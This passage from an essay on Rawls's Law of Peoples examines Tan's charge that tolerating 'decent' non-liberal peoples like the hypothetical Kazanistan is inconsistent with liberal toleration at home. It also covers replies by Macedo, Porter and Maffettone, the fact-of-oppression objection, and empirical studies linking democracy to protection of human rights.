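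Williams, who defends Rawls, thinks it would be a mistake to read him as leaving room for "soft" democracy promotion towards decent peoples. He argues that if a decent people has built its political system by using its own reason, liberals who condemn that system by trying to change it fail to respect the people. He thinks liberals should be ready to accept such a system permanently, rather than treat it as a future democracy. This seems right about government programmes designed to make Kazanistan liberal. But it is too strict if it means that a liberal government must keep quiet, because Rawls says liberal peoples have a right to raise objections.

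### How much difference it makes

Tan acknowledges that the two views may differ little in practice on intervention, since wars for liberal rights would rarely be justified, but says that other important differences remain. Both Rawls and Tan oppose invading Kazanistan, Rawls because he thinks it has a claim not to be invaded, and Tan because he thinks an invasion would fail tests such as proportionality and last resort.

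Tan and Rawls differ more over money and trade. On Tan's view, the European Union could offer Kazanistan lower tariffs in return for opening its courts. Rawls would reject this offer if the reasons against subsidies also apply to tariffs. Governments make such offers far more often than they go to war.

The gap could become very wide if cosmopolitans took one of Tan's suggestions seriously. He would make a state's sovereignty depend on meeting standards of liberal justice, so other peoples need not treat a government as speaking for its people merely because it is in control. He cites as an example Pogge's idea that an authoritarian regime may have no right to borrow on world markets or sell its country's resources. Tan does not say whether he would apply this to a decent people, but Kazanistan fails his standard for sovereignty. If foreign banks stopped lending to its government and foreign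 companies stopped buying its oil, ordinary people there would suffer much as they would under an embargo. Cosmopolitans who want to avoid invading Kazanistan should also say how much economic harm to its people they would accept.

For most real countries, however, the choice between the two theories matters less. Rawls counts a government that tortures prisoners as an outlaw, so he too would allow other peoples to condemn it, refuse it assistance and, in grave cases, impose sanctions. He also allows donors to insist on human rights when a country is too poor or disorganised to be decent. The theories differ mainly over countries that come close to decency, such as Jordan and Malaysia, which Tan names. Under either theory, an American ambassador to such a country could say in public that its religious restrictions are unjust, but only Tan's would allow her to add that American aid would increase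 if the government removed them.

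## The charge of inconsistency: illiberal doctrines at home, illiberal governments abroad

Rawls supports this restraint by analogy with toleration at home. He argues that a liberal people should accept a decent society just as a liberal society respects its citizens' religions and philosophies, and that demanding liberal institutions everywhere would fail to express liberalism's own idea of toleration. Tan has argued since 1998 that the analogy fails, and that a liberal who applied the domestic idea consistently would refuse to tolerate decent peoples.

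### The failed analogy

Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, directed the argument at the 1993 lecture. A longer version comes from Tan, in *Toleration, Diversity and Global Justice*, his doctoral thesis, and in 2005 he renewed it against the book. In outline it runs as follows:

1. At home, liberals tolerate religions and philosophies that are not liberal, provided their followers accept liberal political institutions.
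2. At home, liberals do not tolerate non-liberal politics. They resist attempts to replace equal citizenship with something else.
3. Decent peoples are non-liberal in their politics, since they deny their members equal liberty and equal political rights.
4. Decent peoples therefore resemble what liberals refuse to tolerate at home.
5. So toleration at home gives liberals no reason to tolerate decent peoples, and unless they have some other reason, consistency requires them not to.

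Suppose a Catholic thinks that obedience to the Pope matters more than independence of mind. She has a non-liberal view of how to live, and Rawls's domestic theory protects it. If she also thinks that only Catholics should vote, she has a non-liberal view of politics, and the same theory opposes it.

Tan explains the difference by distinguishing neutrality about how to live from neutrality about how to govern. A state can stay neutral between Catholics and atheists only if neither group can take over the government and impose its views, so the state has to defend the constitution that prevents this. He quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that anyone who proposes a political theory must claim that it is true, and therefore that theories contradicting it are false. Rawls accepts something similar at home. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* that Tan quotes, he admits that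 if somebody insists that salvation justifies civil strife, liberals may have to deny the religious claim itself, which they had hoped to avoid.

Liberal democracies tolerate some non-liberal political views. The Reformed Political Party, a small Calvinist party that wants the state to follow biblical law, has sat in the Dutch parliament since 1922. Germany is stricter. Its Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Still, Dutch liberals who tolerate the Calvinists' speeches would not let them abolish freedom of religion. Tan's premise is true if it concerns what governments may enact, and that is enough for his argument, because Kazanistan has enacted its religious test.

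One could reply that liberals treat foreign governments more gently only because they have less power over them. A liberal state can make female genital mutilation a crime at home but not in another country. Tan answers that a lack of power limits what liberals can do about a practice but gives them no reason to judge it acceptable. Rawls could not appeal to a lack of power anyway, since he wants liberals to tolerate decent peoples even when liberals have the power to change them.

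In the 1993 lecture, Rawls offered a different defence. He said that standards of reasonableness relax as toleration extends to more societies, and that a law of peoples which treated all persons as free and equal would rest on too narrow a basis. Tan asks why a narrow basis is a fault abroad if it is acceptable at home, where Rawls does not weaken his principles to win over people who reject democracy. If the answer is only that the world contains many non-liberal governments, Rawls has adjusted liberal principles to suit the parties he wants to include. The result would be a modus vivendi, the kind of compromise he says he is trying to avoid.

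By 1999 Rawls had a better way of describing decent societies, as neither fully reasonable nor fully unreasonable. A doctrine that denies liberty of conscience entirely is fully unreasonable, and a fully reasonable one grants it equally to everyone. Kazanistan's official religion falls in between, because the government lets Christians worship but bars them from some offices. But a political party in a liberal country could hold exactly the same doctrine, and Rawls would not give it the benefit of this middle category.

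### The same rule in two places

Suppose a Lutheran party in Germany introduces a bill to amend the constitution so that only Lutherans can be ministers or high court judges. The bill is modelled on Rawls's Kazanistan. It protects everyone's right to worship, creates a council for each of the other religions and one for atheists, and obliges ministers to answer the councils' objections. The party sincerely believes that Lutheran government would be good for all Germans.

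Under Rawls's domestic theory, the party's members may believe what they like about the proper religion for a government, and their church may insist that all its pastors be Lutheran. But legislators should vote against the bill, even if most voters want it, because it would make other Germans second-class citizens. The councils do not make it acceptable. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of a much lower office in 1961, when it ruled that Maryland could not refuse to make Roy Torcaso a notary public because he would not declare a belief in God.

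Kazanistan has the same rule, with the same safeguards and the same sincerity behind it. Rawls again says that the rule is unjust by liberal principles, yet he concludes that the institutions it belongs to deserve respect and that other peoples should treat the government as an equal. Tan calls it "blatantly inconsistent" that a liberal state would criticise a religious group at home for stopping its members from voting in public elections, while Rawls's 1993 lecture seemed to forbid the state to criticise a foreign government that denied its citizens the same right.

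The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because the verdict on the German bill concerns what Germans should do about their own constitution, while the verdict on Kazanistan concerns what foreigners should do about another country's. A fairer test compares what foreigners should do in each case. If the Lutherans won and the amendment took effect, Germany would no longer be a liberal society, but it might well meet Rawls's criteria of decency. Rawls does not discuss a liberal people that changes in this way, but by his criteria Brazil would have to treat the new Germany exactly as it treats Kazanistan. German Catholics would have the same complaint against their government as the Christian lawyer has against hers. Foreigners may not impose sanctions on either country over the rule, even though it is unjust in both.

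This answers one version of the charge, that Rawls calls the same law unjust in one place and just in another. It does not fully answer Tan, because Rawls asks liberals for respect as well as restraint. Suppose a German foreign minister argues in parliament that the Lutherans' plan shows contempt for equal citizenship. The next day she receives Kazanistan's ministers and has to regard the institutions that put them in office as worthy of respect. She can easily explain why she does not impose sanctions on Kazanistan. It is harder for her to explain why having consultation councils makes its constitution worthy of respect when adding the same councils to the Lutherans' plan would not do the same for that plan.

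She might say that she is comparing Kazanistan with what governments are usually like, and the Lutherans' Germany with the liberal Germany it would replace. People do judge this way, as when a teacher praises a beginner for an essay that would disappoint her from her best student. But Rawls cannot rely on this explanation, because he does not present decent peoples as beginners and thinks they qualify for equal standing as they are.

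### Leaving a church and leaving a country

Tan also makes an argument about dissenters. A woman who objects to her church's refusal to ordain women can leave it and keep her job, her flat and her vote, and the police will protect her if the church tries to punish her for leaving. Liberals can therefore tolerate the church's rule without abandoning her. They might hope that Kazanistan's Christians have similar protection, because Rawls requires a decent people to allow and help its members to emigrate.

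Tan thinks this protection is much weaker. If the Christian lawyer emigrates, she leaves her parents, her clients, the language she argues in and a legal training that may be almost useless in a foreign court. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls leaving one's country "a grave step" and concludes that the right to leave a church makes people's acceptance of its authority free, but the right to emigrate does not do the same for their government's authority. The thesis adds that the people with the strongest reasons to emigrate are often the least able to afford it.

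She also needs another country to let her in, and Rawls does not require any people to admit her. He allows peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration, partly to protect their political culture. The 1951 Refugee Convention would not help her either, because it covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and nobody in Kazanistan persecutes her. Tan concludes that without a right of entry elsewhere, her right to leave is "a right in name only". Someone who leaves a church does not have this problem, because she already belongs to the wider society.

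Leaving a country is often harder than leaving a community within one, but not always. A Norwegian nurse who moves to Stockholm probably gives up less than a man who leaves the strict religious community where he has spent his whole life, if his wife, children and employer all stay. Tan acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether the right to leave protects people well enough even inside a liberal state.

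A firmer difference is that the man in the strict community is also a citizen. He can vote for a party that promises better schools for the community's children, and he can sue the community's elders. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls allows associations to offer their members unequal terms partly because the members already have the status of free and equal citizens. The Christian lawyer does not have that status, and Tan points out that she has no global democracy in which to vote for policies that might change her country.

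In a footnote, Rawls answers the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless if no country will accept the emigrant. He says that many rights are pointless in this sense, such as the rights to marry, to invite people to one's house and to make a promise, because "it takes two to make good on these rights." A man whom nobody wants to marry still has the right to marry, and it protects him from a government that would forbid it.

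A right to emigrate can exist without a right to immigrate, as a right to marry can exist although no one is obliged to marry you. But Rawls says that a hierarchical society must allow and assist emigration because religious freedom there may be unequal. Unlike the right to marry, then, the right to emigrate is meant to compensate for something, and it cannot do that if no other society will admit the people who want to leave. Similarly, a landlord who refuses to mend the roof cannot defend himself by saying that his tenant is free to move if there are no other houses to rent.

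Rawls seems to take this point seriously, because he adds that for religious minorities the right should not be "merely formal". He could have gone further and said that liberal peoples must admit those who leave decent societies because of unequal religious freedom. That would be fair, since liberal peoples are asking the lawyer to put up with their toleration of her government. Rawls's worry about protecting a people's political culture hardly applies to someone who moves to live under equal laws. Tan thinks Rawls could not treat such people as refugees without implying that their own government had wronged them, but Rawls already says that decent societies are unjust by liberal principles. A liberal people could admit the lawyer on that ground without claiming that Kazanistan had broken the Law of Peoples.

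Even so, a duty to admit emigrants would solve only part of the problem. Rawls suggests in his introduction that the main causes of immigration, such as persecution, famine and political oppression, would disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. But the lawyer would still have her reason for leaving, and most people in her position would probably prefer to stay and have the law changed.

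### Equal churches with unequal members

Rawls replied to the charge of inconsistency that churches and universities can deal with one another as equals although their internal rules differ. Tan's argument is compatible with this. A German government can consult Catholic bishops and Congregational ministers as equals about religious schools because neither church is trying to govern Germany. If the bishops asked for a law that only Catholics could be judges, the government would still consult them about schools but treat this request as it treated the Lutherans' bill.

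The examples support Rawls better when read with a remark he makes at the end of his discussion of decent peoples. He says that the principles of justice for a liberal democracy apply to its basic institutions, but not to its churches or universities, to relations between peoples, or to the basic institutions of every society. Someone can consistently want parliament to be elected without wanting an orchestra to elect its conductor. On this view, equal liberty is a standard for the basic institutions of a liberal democracy, and a critic who complains that Rawls does not apply it everywhere has misunderstood its purpose.

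It is hard to say why the standard of equal liberty should not apply to Kazanistan's government. Orchestras and churches differ from governments because people can refuse to join them and they have no prisons. But Kazanistan's government, like Germany's, collects taxes, punishes crimes and makes rules for people who never chose to be subject to them. If this power gives Germans a claim to equal liberty, it gives a Christian lawyer in Kazanistan the same claim against her own government.

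Rawls could say that the claim rests instead on a public culture Germans already share, in which they think of one another as free and equal citizens. He does draw his domestic principles from such ideas. But then a liberal would have to tell the lawyer that she has no claim to equal liberty because most of her neighbours do not believe in it, and most liberals would not say the same to a Black American in the segregated South. Rawls's safer answer is that by liberal standards the lawyer is wronged, but that this does not affect her government's standing among peoples. That answer keeps his position consistent, but the analogy with churches and universities then gives it little support.

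### Why having a state might matter

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same difficulty about groups. She objected that Rawls lets a group have great power over individuals if it is concentrated enough to form a state, but does not explain why statehood should earn it this treatment. Lutherans in Germany and Muslims in Kazanistan could hold the same view of religion and high office, but on Rawls's account only the Muslims would get respect for institutions based on it.

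Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, defends Rawls against this objection. He thinks the reason for respecting decent peoples is the moral importance of collective self-government. He agrees with the critics that the variety of the world's cultures cannot be the reason, because this would leave justice "held hostage to the brute facts of global diversity". A people makes rules for property and family life, supports its sick and unemployed, keeps order, and may send its young adults to die in its defence. Its members are jointly responsible for the results. Americans, he says, take responsibility for what happens in Mississippi in a way they do not for what happens in Ontario.

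A people with these responsibilities should have room to make its own choices, including some bad ones. Macedo insists that it must earn this freedom: every group needs a voice, officials must give real answers, and no group may rule the others by fear. If a people that meets these conditions goes wrong, the mistake is "theirs to make", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Arthur Applbaum.

This helps to explain the two verdicts on the religious test. German voters have to defeat the Lutherans' bill because they will be responsible for the law if it passes, but they are not responsible in that way for Kazanistan's constitution. This also answers part of Nussbaum's question, since a church does not have to run a health service or defend a border, so it has less need of the freedom to settle such matters for itself.

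But the powers on Macedo's list are also the best reasons for demanding equal liberty from whoever holds them. A church can expel a woman it disagrees with, while a state can take her property and imprison her. When a group gets a state, its dissenters need more protection than before, yet Macedo gives the group more freedom. He could reply that this is only freedom from foreign interference. That would be a good reply if he were defending restraint, but he is defending full respect for the group's institutions, and it is odd for respect to increase along with the danger to dissenters.

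It also matters who made the mistake. Macedo says that peoples deserve respect for ruling themselves so long as all their members take part. The Christian lawyer's representatives were heard, but her government's religious test excluded them from the decision. Macedo admits that one may worry whether changes are legitimate when women negotiate them from an unequal position. He adds that women in traditional societies often want to gain power without giving up their membership, and may not be eager for outsiders to intervene. This may be true of the lawyer too, but it is a reason to ask her what she wants before assuming that she is content with her government's standing.

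Macedo's second defence is that liberal countries themselves disagree about basic matters of justice. Writing in 2004, he points out that Britain has a monarch, an established church and a law against blasphemy, that Canada restricts group libel, and that Germany bans parties the United States would protect. John Stuart Mill, himself a liberal, wanted to give extra votes to the well-educated. Norway is an even closer parallel to Kazanistan, because until 2012 its constitution required more than half the cabinet to belong to the state religion. Nobody proposed to deprive Norway of its equal standing.

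Norway's rule shows that liberals can overlook a religious test in a country they otherwise admire. But the rule left nearly half the posts open to non-Lutherans, who could also vote for the members of parliament who eventually abolished it. Mill's scheme gave some people extra votes but denied no one the vote because of religion. The variation that Macedo describes blurs the line between liberal and decent peoples, and a critic such as Tan may have to accept that some liberal countries have shameful laws. Kazanistan still differs greatly from Norway, because its excluded citizens cannot vote to end their exclusion.

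### A duty to justify

Thomas Porter offered a different defence in 2012, arguing that toleration at home and toleration abroad rest on the same principle of justification. This principle requires liberals to justify their principles to non-liberals who are willing to comply with them for the right reasons, that is, from a sense of justice and not merely from fear or self-interest. Pietro Maffettone reports this defence in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* and considers it a strong answer to Tan.

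At home, this gives liberals a duty to a devout Catholic who rejects Mill's ideas about individuality but sincerely accepts equal citizenship. They must offer her principles that she can accept from her own point of view, not simply tell her that Mill was right. Abroad, they have the same duty to Kazanistan, which sincerely accepts that peoples should keep treaties, honour human rights and refrain from aggression. Tan says that the analogy fails because a religion is not a government. On Porter's account, this difference does not matter, because the Catholic and Kazanistan are alike in their willingness to comply.

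The principle also explains why Rawls treats the Lutheran party differently from Kazanistan. German liberals ask the Lutherans to accept equal citizenship, and the Lutherans refuse, so liberals need not look for principles that suit them. Liberal peoples ask Kazanistan to accept the Law of Peoples, and it agrees. No one asks it to adopt a liberal constitution, so its lack of one does not count against it.

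This is the best of the replies because it finds a real similarity where Tan sees none, but it depends on what liberals ask decent peoples to accept. As Maffettone states the principle, it protects those willing to comply with "a liberal conception of justice". Kazanistan complies with a liberal conception of justice between peoples but rejects every liberal conception of domestic justice. If liberal peoples included equal liberty among their shared principles, Kazanistan would be in the same position as the Lutherans. Porter's argument therefore supports Rawls only if liberal peoples are right to leave equal liberty out, and Maffettone says that it leaves the choice of principles open. It also leaves open whether a government that imposes one religion's priorities on people of other religions must be oppressing them.

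At home, liberals owe a justification to every citizen who is willing to cooperate on fair terms, but abroad, on Porter's account, they offer it to peoples. Yet the rules of the Society of Peoples also affect the Christian lawyer, because they forbid sanctions against the government that excludes her, and those sanctions might have helped her. She may be willing to obey the rules for the right reasons, and could ask for a justification of her own. Rawls could tell her that the rules keep the peace, secure her human rights and protect her country from stronger ones. She might accept this, or she might reply that the rules could have had all these advantages and still allowed some pressure on her behalf.

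### Where the fault lies

Critics who think Rawls went wrong disagree about why. In the early paper *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan says that the trouble with Rawls's account of toleration abroad is a symptom of a more fundamental problem with the idea of toleration in political liberalism, the theory of domestic justice that Rawls began with.

Tan argues in the thesis that every group has dissenters, so a theory that tolerates internally non-liberal groups must choose between respecting the group and supporting the members who want more freedom. At home, this problem is hidden because dissenters can leave and the state's ordinary policies gradually make many groups more liberal. For example, schools have to teach children about their rights as citizens, and Rawls accepts with regret that this may lead some of them towards a liberal outlook on life in general. Abroad,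 there is no world school system to have this effect, and a decent government may censor the foreign books and films that might.

Tan also thinks that Rawls cannot rely too heavily on the schools. If they eventually made every church liberal, a strict believer would have no reason to prefer Rawls's political liberalism to Mill's more ambitious kind, since both would make her church liberal. Rawls must therefore hope that the schools' influence is limited, but then some dissenters get no help from them. Tan says a sound theory should not depend on circumstances that are "fortuitous and contingent". He recommends comprehensive liberalism, which values people's ability to examine and revise their aims in every part of life, and would therefore support the dissenters in Kazanistan.

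The weakness of this diagnosis is that dissenters' protections at home are not a matter of luck, because political liberalism requires the state to guarantee everyone the right to leave a church, an equal vote and an education in citizenship. If these are missing in Kazanistan, the natural conclusion is that Rawls does not apply political liberalism abroad.

Tan's own argument about the analogy points to the same conclusion. He says political liberalism does not tolerate non-liberal politics at home, and that Rawls relaxed this limit abroad without a good reason. If so, political liberals can object to Rawls without giving up political liberalism. In the 2005 article Tan argues more simply that a liberal theory of international justice must extend its standard commitments to everyone, and this seems the stronger position. Comprehensive liberalism also has a problem at home. It tolerates only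 ways of life that are internally liberal, so it would have to withhold toleration from a church that ordains only men, and many liberals who sympathise with Kazanistan's Christians would not want that.

Blake gives another diagnosis. He thinks reciprocity, the method of seeking terms that others can reasonably accept, works differently at home and abroad. At home it produces both stability and respect for each individual as a moral agent. When German legislators defeat the Lutherans' bill, they protect every citizen's equal status and preserve a constitution that Catholics, Muslims and atheists can all support. Because liberals get both results, they do not have to decide which matters more.

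Abroad, liberal peoples have to choose between terms that Kazanistan's government can accept and terms that respect the lawyer as they respect their own citizens. With the first, they can expect stable relations, but they let the government speak for people whom it treats as less than equal. The government will reject the second. Blake thinks Rawls hides this choice by assuming that toleration abroad can only mean tolerating different forms of political organisation. In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone, who defends Rawls, sees a similar conflict between the liberal commitments to justifying principles and to a particular kind of domestic justice.

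According to Blake, Rawls has two liberal aims, stability and respect, which normally go together. Blake thinks Rawls gives up more respect than he admits when the two conflict, but does not contradict himself. Rawls would object that he is not choosing stability over respect, because the peace he wants depends on respect between peoples. But respecting a people is not the same as respecting each of its members.

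The choice may sometimes be less stark than Blake suggests. Liberal peoples can recognise Kazanistan's government, object publicly to its religious test, and offer the lawyer a home if she wants to leave. But if she wants to stay and become a judge, they can do nothing more for her without pressuring a government that Rawls says they must treat as an equal.

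## Oppression in a society built on one doctrine

Rawls can ask liberals to respect Kazanistan's institutions only if those institutions do not oppress the people who live under them. Neufeld (2005), in *Civic respect, political liberalism, and non-liberal societies*, and Caney (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and the Law of Peoples*, argue that this condition is hard to meet. Their objection is based on Rawls's own writing about societies that try to stay united around one religion or philosophy.

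### The fact of oppression

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls describes three lasting facts about democratic societies. Reasonable pluralism is permanent in them. Their citizens could go on sharing a single comprehensive doctrine only if the state used its power oppressively, which Rawls calls the fact of oppression. And to avoid constant conflict, a democracy needs the free and willing support of its citizens.

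Rawls illustrates the fact of oppression with the medieval Inquisition. He thinks the Inquisition was no accident, because a society united in the Catholic faith could stay united only by suppressing heresy. He says the same about secular doctrines, including liberal ones. A society united around Kant's philosophy, for example, would also have to suppress dissent to stay united over generations.

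As *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* sets it out, the objection to decent peoples runs as follows:

1. A decent people contains religious minorities and political dissenters, and there is no reason to expect them to disappear.
2. Its idea of justice belongs to a comprehensive doctrine, often a religion.
3. By the fact of oppression, a society that contains such differences can stay united on one doctrine only through oppressive state power.
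4. So a decent people must either oppress its dissenters or lose the free support that Rawls says it has.

If Kazanistan oppresses its Christians, liberals should not respect its institutions. If it does not, Rawls seems to have described a society that could not last. Either way, he would have reached different conclusions in his two books about similar circumstances.

### What counts as oppression

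In his 2015 defence of Rawls, Pietro Maffettone begins by arguing that a state can reduce the differences between people without oppressing them. A state reduces differences when it makes every child learn the national language or bans polygamy, but few people would call either policy oppressive. If reducing differences were enough, Maffettone points out, most uses of state power would count as oppression.

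To call a law oppressive, someone needs a view of how a state should use its power. Maffettone calls oppression "a derivative concept" for this reason. A person who thinks all taxation is theft may say that income tax oppresses her. Her neighbour, who thinks the rich owe something to the poor, will disagree. They have to argue about justice, because examining the tax more closely won't settle the matter.

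In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls judges oppression by a liberal standard. A democratic government that wanted all its citizens to remain Catholic would have to ban books, close other churches and punish people who left the Church. Maffettone thinks such a government would be oppressive in Rawls's sense because it would violate the freedoms that a liberal society is supposed to guarantee.

He then argues that critics who call Kazanistan's government oppressive because it denies equal liberty are using the same liberal benchmark. They assume that every society must protect the freedoms of a liberal democracy, and so that every society should be liberal. But Rawls is asking whether liberals should accept a society that is not liberal, and nobody can answer that by assuming that every society should be liberal.

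This is a fair reply to the charge that Rawls contradicts himself. If he judges each government by a different benchmark, he can say that a German government which kept its citizens Lutheran by law would oppress them, and that a decent government does not oppress its members merely by favouring a religion. It is a weaker reply to someone who simply thinks that Kazanistan oppresses its Christians. A standard can apply to a society that does not accept it. Slaves in South Carolina were oppressed in 1850 even though the state's constitution gave them no rights.

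Maffettone considers the suggestion that liberal principles might simply be universal. He replies that justifying principles to non-liberals conflicts with insisting on liberal justice, and he does not try to say how liberals should resolve the conflict. So his argument stops critics from taking the liberal benchmark for granted, but it does not show that the benchmark is wrong for Kazanistan.

### A standard for dissenters who are not liberals

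If the liberal benchmark were the only one, Maffettone's reply would wrongly imply that no government outside the liberal world could oppress anybody, and that even the Inquisition was not oppressive. He plainly does not want this result, since he says that a decent government could not simply use force to eliminate the differences among its people and has to take dissent seriously.

Rawls's idea of decency gives a test for oppression that does not require equal liberty. By this test, Kazanistan would oppress its Christians if the police broke up their services, or if officials refused to hear their objections on the ground that Christians cannot understand public affairs. Rawls also says that laws supported merely by force are "grounds for rebellion and resistance", and he describes the oppression and abuse of women as "amounting to the violation of their human rights". The Christian lawyer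 who can never become a high judge has suffered none of these things.

Rawls requires that a decent people's religion or philosophy not be "fully unreasonable", as the doctrine of Spain's rulers was in 1492, when they told Jews to convert or leave. It must let people of other religions practise in peace and without fear, and leave them the civic and social conditions they need to do so. But it need not grant them the equal liberty that a fully reasonable doctrine does.

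The space between the two is wide. Another country might keep Christians out of high office, as Kazanistan does, and also bar them from teaching in universities, publishing newspapers and managing large companies, while protecting their churches from vandals. Its doctrine would not deny liberty of conscience entirely, so it would not be fully unreasonable either. Rawls might still exclude this country because its officials could not sincerely claim to serve everyone's good. But the idea of a doctrine that is not fully unreasonable would do little to help him explain where between the two countries respect should stop.

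The standard of decency itself owes something to liberalism. It requires the law to impose genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, and Rawls says in a footnote that this requirement follows from "a liberal conception of justice extended to the Law of Peoples". Liberals who judge Kazanistan by its decency are therefore already applying a standard that came from their own theory. Rawls would say that decent peoples can accept it too. That helps if the aim is agreement between governments, but it does not settle whether the lawyer is oppressed. If critics have to argue that denying people equal liberty is oppressive, Rawls's defenders also have to argue, rather than assume, that a decent society does not oppress its members.

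### Keeping the majority

Critics can also make the objection without using the word "oppression". They can ask what Kazanistan's government would have to do to maintain its official doctrine, and whether a decent government could do it.

The main difficulty lies with its Muslims, because the government needs most of them to go on believing that Islam should guide the state. It does not need its Christians to convert. If a schoolteacher from a Muslim family loses her faith and can explain why in a newspaper, some of her readers may come to agree with her, and their children may never believe at all.

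A society's shared doctrine can lose followers quite fast when people are free to leave it. Ireland's 1937 constitution recognised the "special position" of the Catholic Church while protecting other people's freedom to worship, and voters removed the phrase in 1972. Irish people could read, argue and leave the Church, and many left. The Catholic share of the population fell from about 95 per cent in the 1961 census to 69 per cent in 2022.

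A government could try to avoid this by making it hard to leave. In 2007 Malaysia's highest court refused to order officials to take the word "Islam" off the identity card of Lina Joy, who had become a Christian. The judges held that she first needed an Islamic court to certify that she had left the religion. Until the word was removed, she could not legally marry her Christian fiancé. Malaysia is one of the countries Tan names as close to being decent.

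It is unclear whether a decent people could have such a rule. Rawls accepts Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, subject to questions of interpretation. The article protects the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia objected to this clause when it abstained from the vote in 1948, and Rawls does not say what he thinks about it. If he accepts it as written, Kazanistan has to let the schoolteacher leave Islam. But freedom of expression is not on his list of human rights, so his view might allow the government to stop her from publishing her reasons.

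On this reading, a decent government could teach Islam in state schools, pay for mosques and censor some atheist books, but could not punish people for ceasing to believe. Nobody knows whether such moderate measures would preserve a religious majority for a century.

If Kazanistan's Muslims gradually came to disagree about whether the state should have a religion, they might one day open the high courts to non-Muslims. This would be bad for the government's theologians but not for Rawls, who hopes that decent peoples will become more liberal by themselves. The claim that a decent people could not last is therefore less damaging to his view than the claim that it must be oppressive. A more serious worry is that a government that saw its majority shrinking would be tempted to use harsher methods, and would cease to be decent well before it became liberal.

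### Whether Kazanistan would be so divided

Maffettone doubts that a decent people would face disagreement this deep. His argument starts from a change in Rawls's thinking. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that citizens who grew up under just institutions would come to see acting justly as part of their own good. This seemed to require that they all understand their good in much the same way. Rawls later decided this was unrealistic because of what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons careful and sincere people disagree. For example, evidence about how to live is complicated, and people with different experiences weigh it differently.

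According to Maffettone, a liberal constitution limits the differences that citizens may act on, but it also produces many of those differences by protecting freedom of thought and speech. Decent institutions protect less of this freedom, so people living under them might be less deeply divided. He accepts that they would still disagree and that their disagreement would matter morally. But he thinks it would differ in origin and extent from the pluralism in *Political Liberalism*, and that the problem of oppressive state power in that book arises within the liberal democratic tradition.

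He is probably right that people disagree more when they can read what they like. But the burdens of judgment are not limited to democracies. Martin Luther published his objections to the sale of indulgences in 1517, in an empire with no liberal constitution, and half of Europe was soon divided over religion. Rawls's example of the Inquisition also comes from a non-liberal society. It fits Maffettone's account only because the Inquisition tortured people and had some killed for their beliefs, which a decent government could not do either.

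Low disagreement is also poor evidence that dissenters have little to complain about. If Kazanistan's schoolteacher cannot publish her doubts, fewer people will come to share them, and she will be more isolated.

Neufeld gives a reason for applying a liberal standard to Kazanistan that does not simply take liberalism for granted. He thinks the most basic principle of political liberalism is equal "civic respect" for citizens, and he disagrees with critics who say Rawls went wrong about decent peoples by making toleration the most basic principle. Rawls holds that a liberal state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all its citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, and Neufeld thinks this requirement rests on civic respect. He argues that political liberals must apply the principle of civic respect in every pluralist society, and that most decent hierarchical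 societies are pluralist.

On this view, it does not matter how Kazanistan came to have both Muslims and Christians, or whether they are as divided as the Irish. Because they live under the same laws and do not share a religion, lawmakers owe everyone terms that do not depend on Islam being true. Maffettone says in a note that he has set aside the part of Neufeld's case about civic respect. His objection that critics assume a liberal benchmark works against those who give no reason for using it, but Neufeld gives one, based on the religious diversity that Rawls himself attributes to Kazanistan.

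Rawls could reply that civic respect presupposes citizens, meaning people who already see themselves as free and equal, whereas Kazanistan's law treats people first as members of groups. But the lawyer did not decide that the law should treat her this way, and it would be strange if a government could owe people less by declining to call them citizens.

In *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation*, Neufeld (2013) returned to the question in response to the philosopher Samuel Freeman's defence of decent societies. Rawls calls the basic institutions of a liberal society a fair system of cooperation, and those of a decent society only a decent one. Neufeld argues that a decent society's institutions cannot be fair. Rawls can accept this and still say that the lawyer, unlike a slave, is cooperating when she pays taxes to a government that protects and hears her but treats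 her unfairly. That seems accurate. Whether she is oppressed depends partly on how serious unfairness must be to count as oppression, and nothing in Rawls's argument shows that only violations of basic human rights are serious enough.

### Whether only democracies protect basic rights

Critics can also accept Rawls's standard but question whether any government without democracy could meet it for long. Rawls concedes that the case for liberal democracy is made if history, supported by political and social thought, shows that hierarchical regimes are "always, or nearly always, oppressive and deny human rights". He mentions that a 1990 human rights agreement in Copenhagen defended democratic rights as a means of protecting other rights.

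Political scientists have tested the link between democracy and basic rights many times. In 1994 Steven Poe and Neal Tate published a study of 153 countries from 1980 to 1987. They used annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department to grade each country on a five-point scale, according to how often its government killed, tortured or imprisoned people for political reasons. The scale ran from countries where this hardly ever happened to countries where terror threatened the whole population. After controlling for wealth, population, war and other factors, they found that more democratic governments were significantly less repressive, and that involvement in civil or international war made governments more repressive.

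These are the abuses that Rawls's short list of human rights forbids, so the finding bears directly on decency, but it does not show how much democracy a country needs to avoid them. In 2004 Christian Davenport and David Armstrong studied this question using data on 147 countries from 1976 to 1996. They found that below a certain level of democracy, small improvements made no discernible difference to repression. Above that level, repression fell as democracy increased. In 2005 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues likewise reported that only the most fully democratic states had better human rights records. They thought accountability was the critical feature, and that competition between several parties mattered more than other aspects of democracy.

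Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy gives people more of a say than they would have under a dictator, but if these studies are right, partial moves toward democracy bring little protection. Its ministers have to answer objections, and nobody can vote them out if the answers are bad. Rawls says that a decent government is viable provided its rulers do not become corrupt, either by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake. Rulers often do become corrupt, which is largely why elections are useful.

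Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones, however, argued in 2014 that measures of democracy and measures of repression partly count the same things. A country that jails opposition leaders will score badly on both, so the link between the two can look stronger than it is. They also found that some features of a country's legal system, such as independent courts, predicted its government's behavior well. This could give Rawls some support, since a decent people must have judges who defend the law in public and sincerely believe that it serves the common good.

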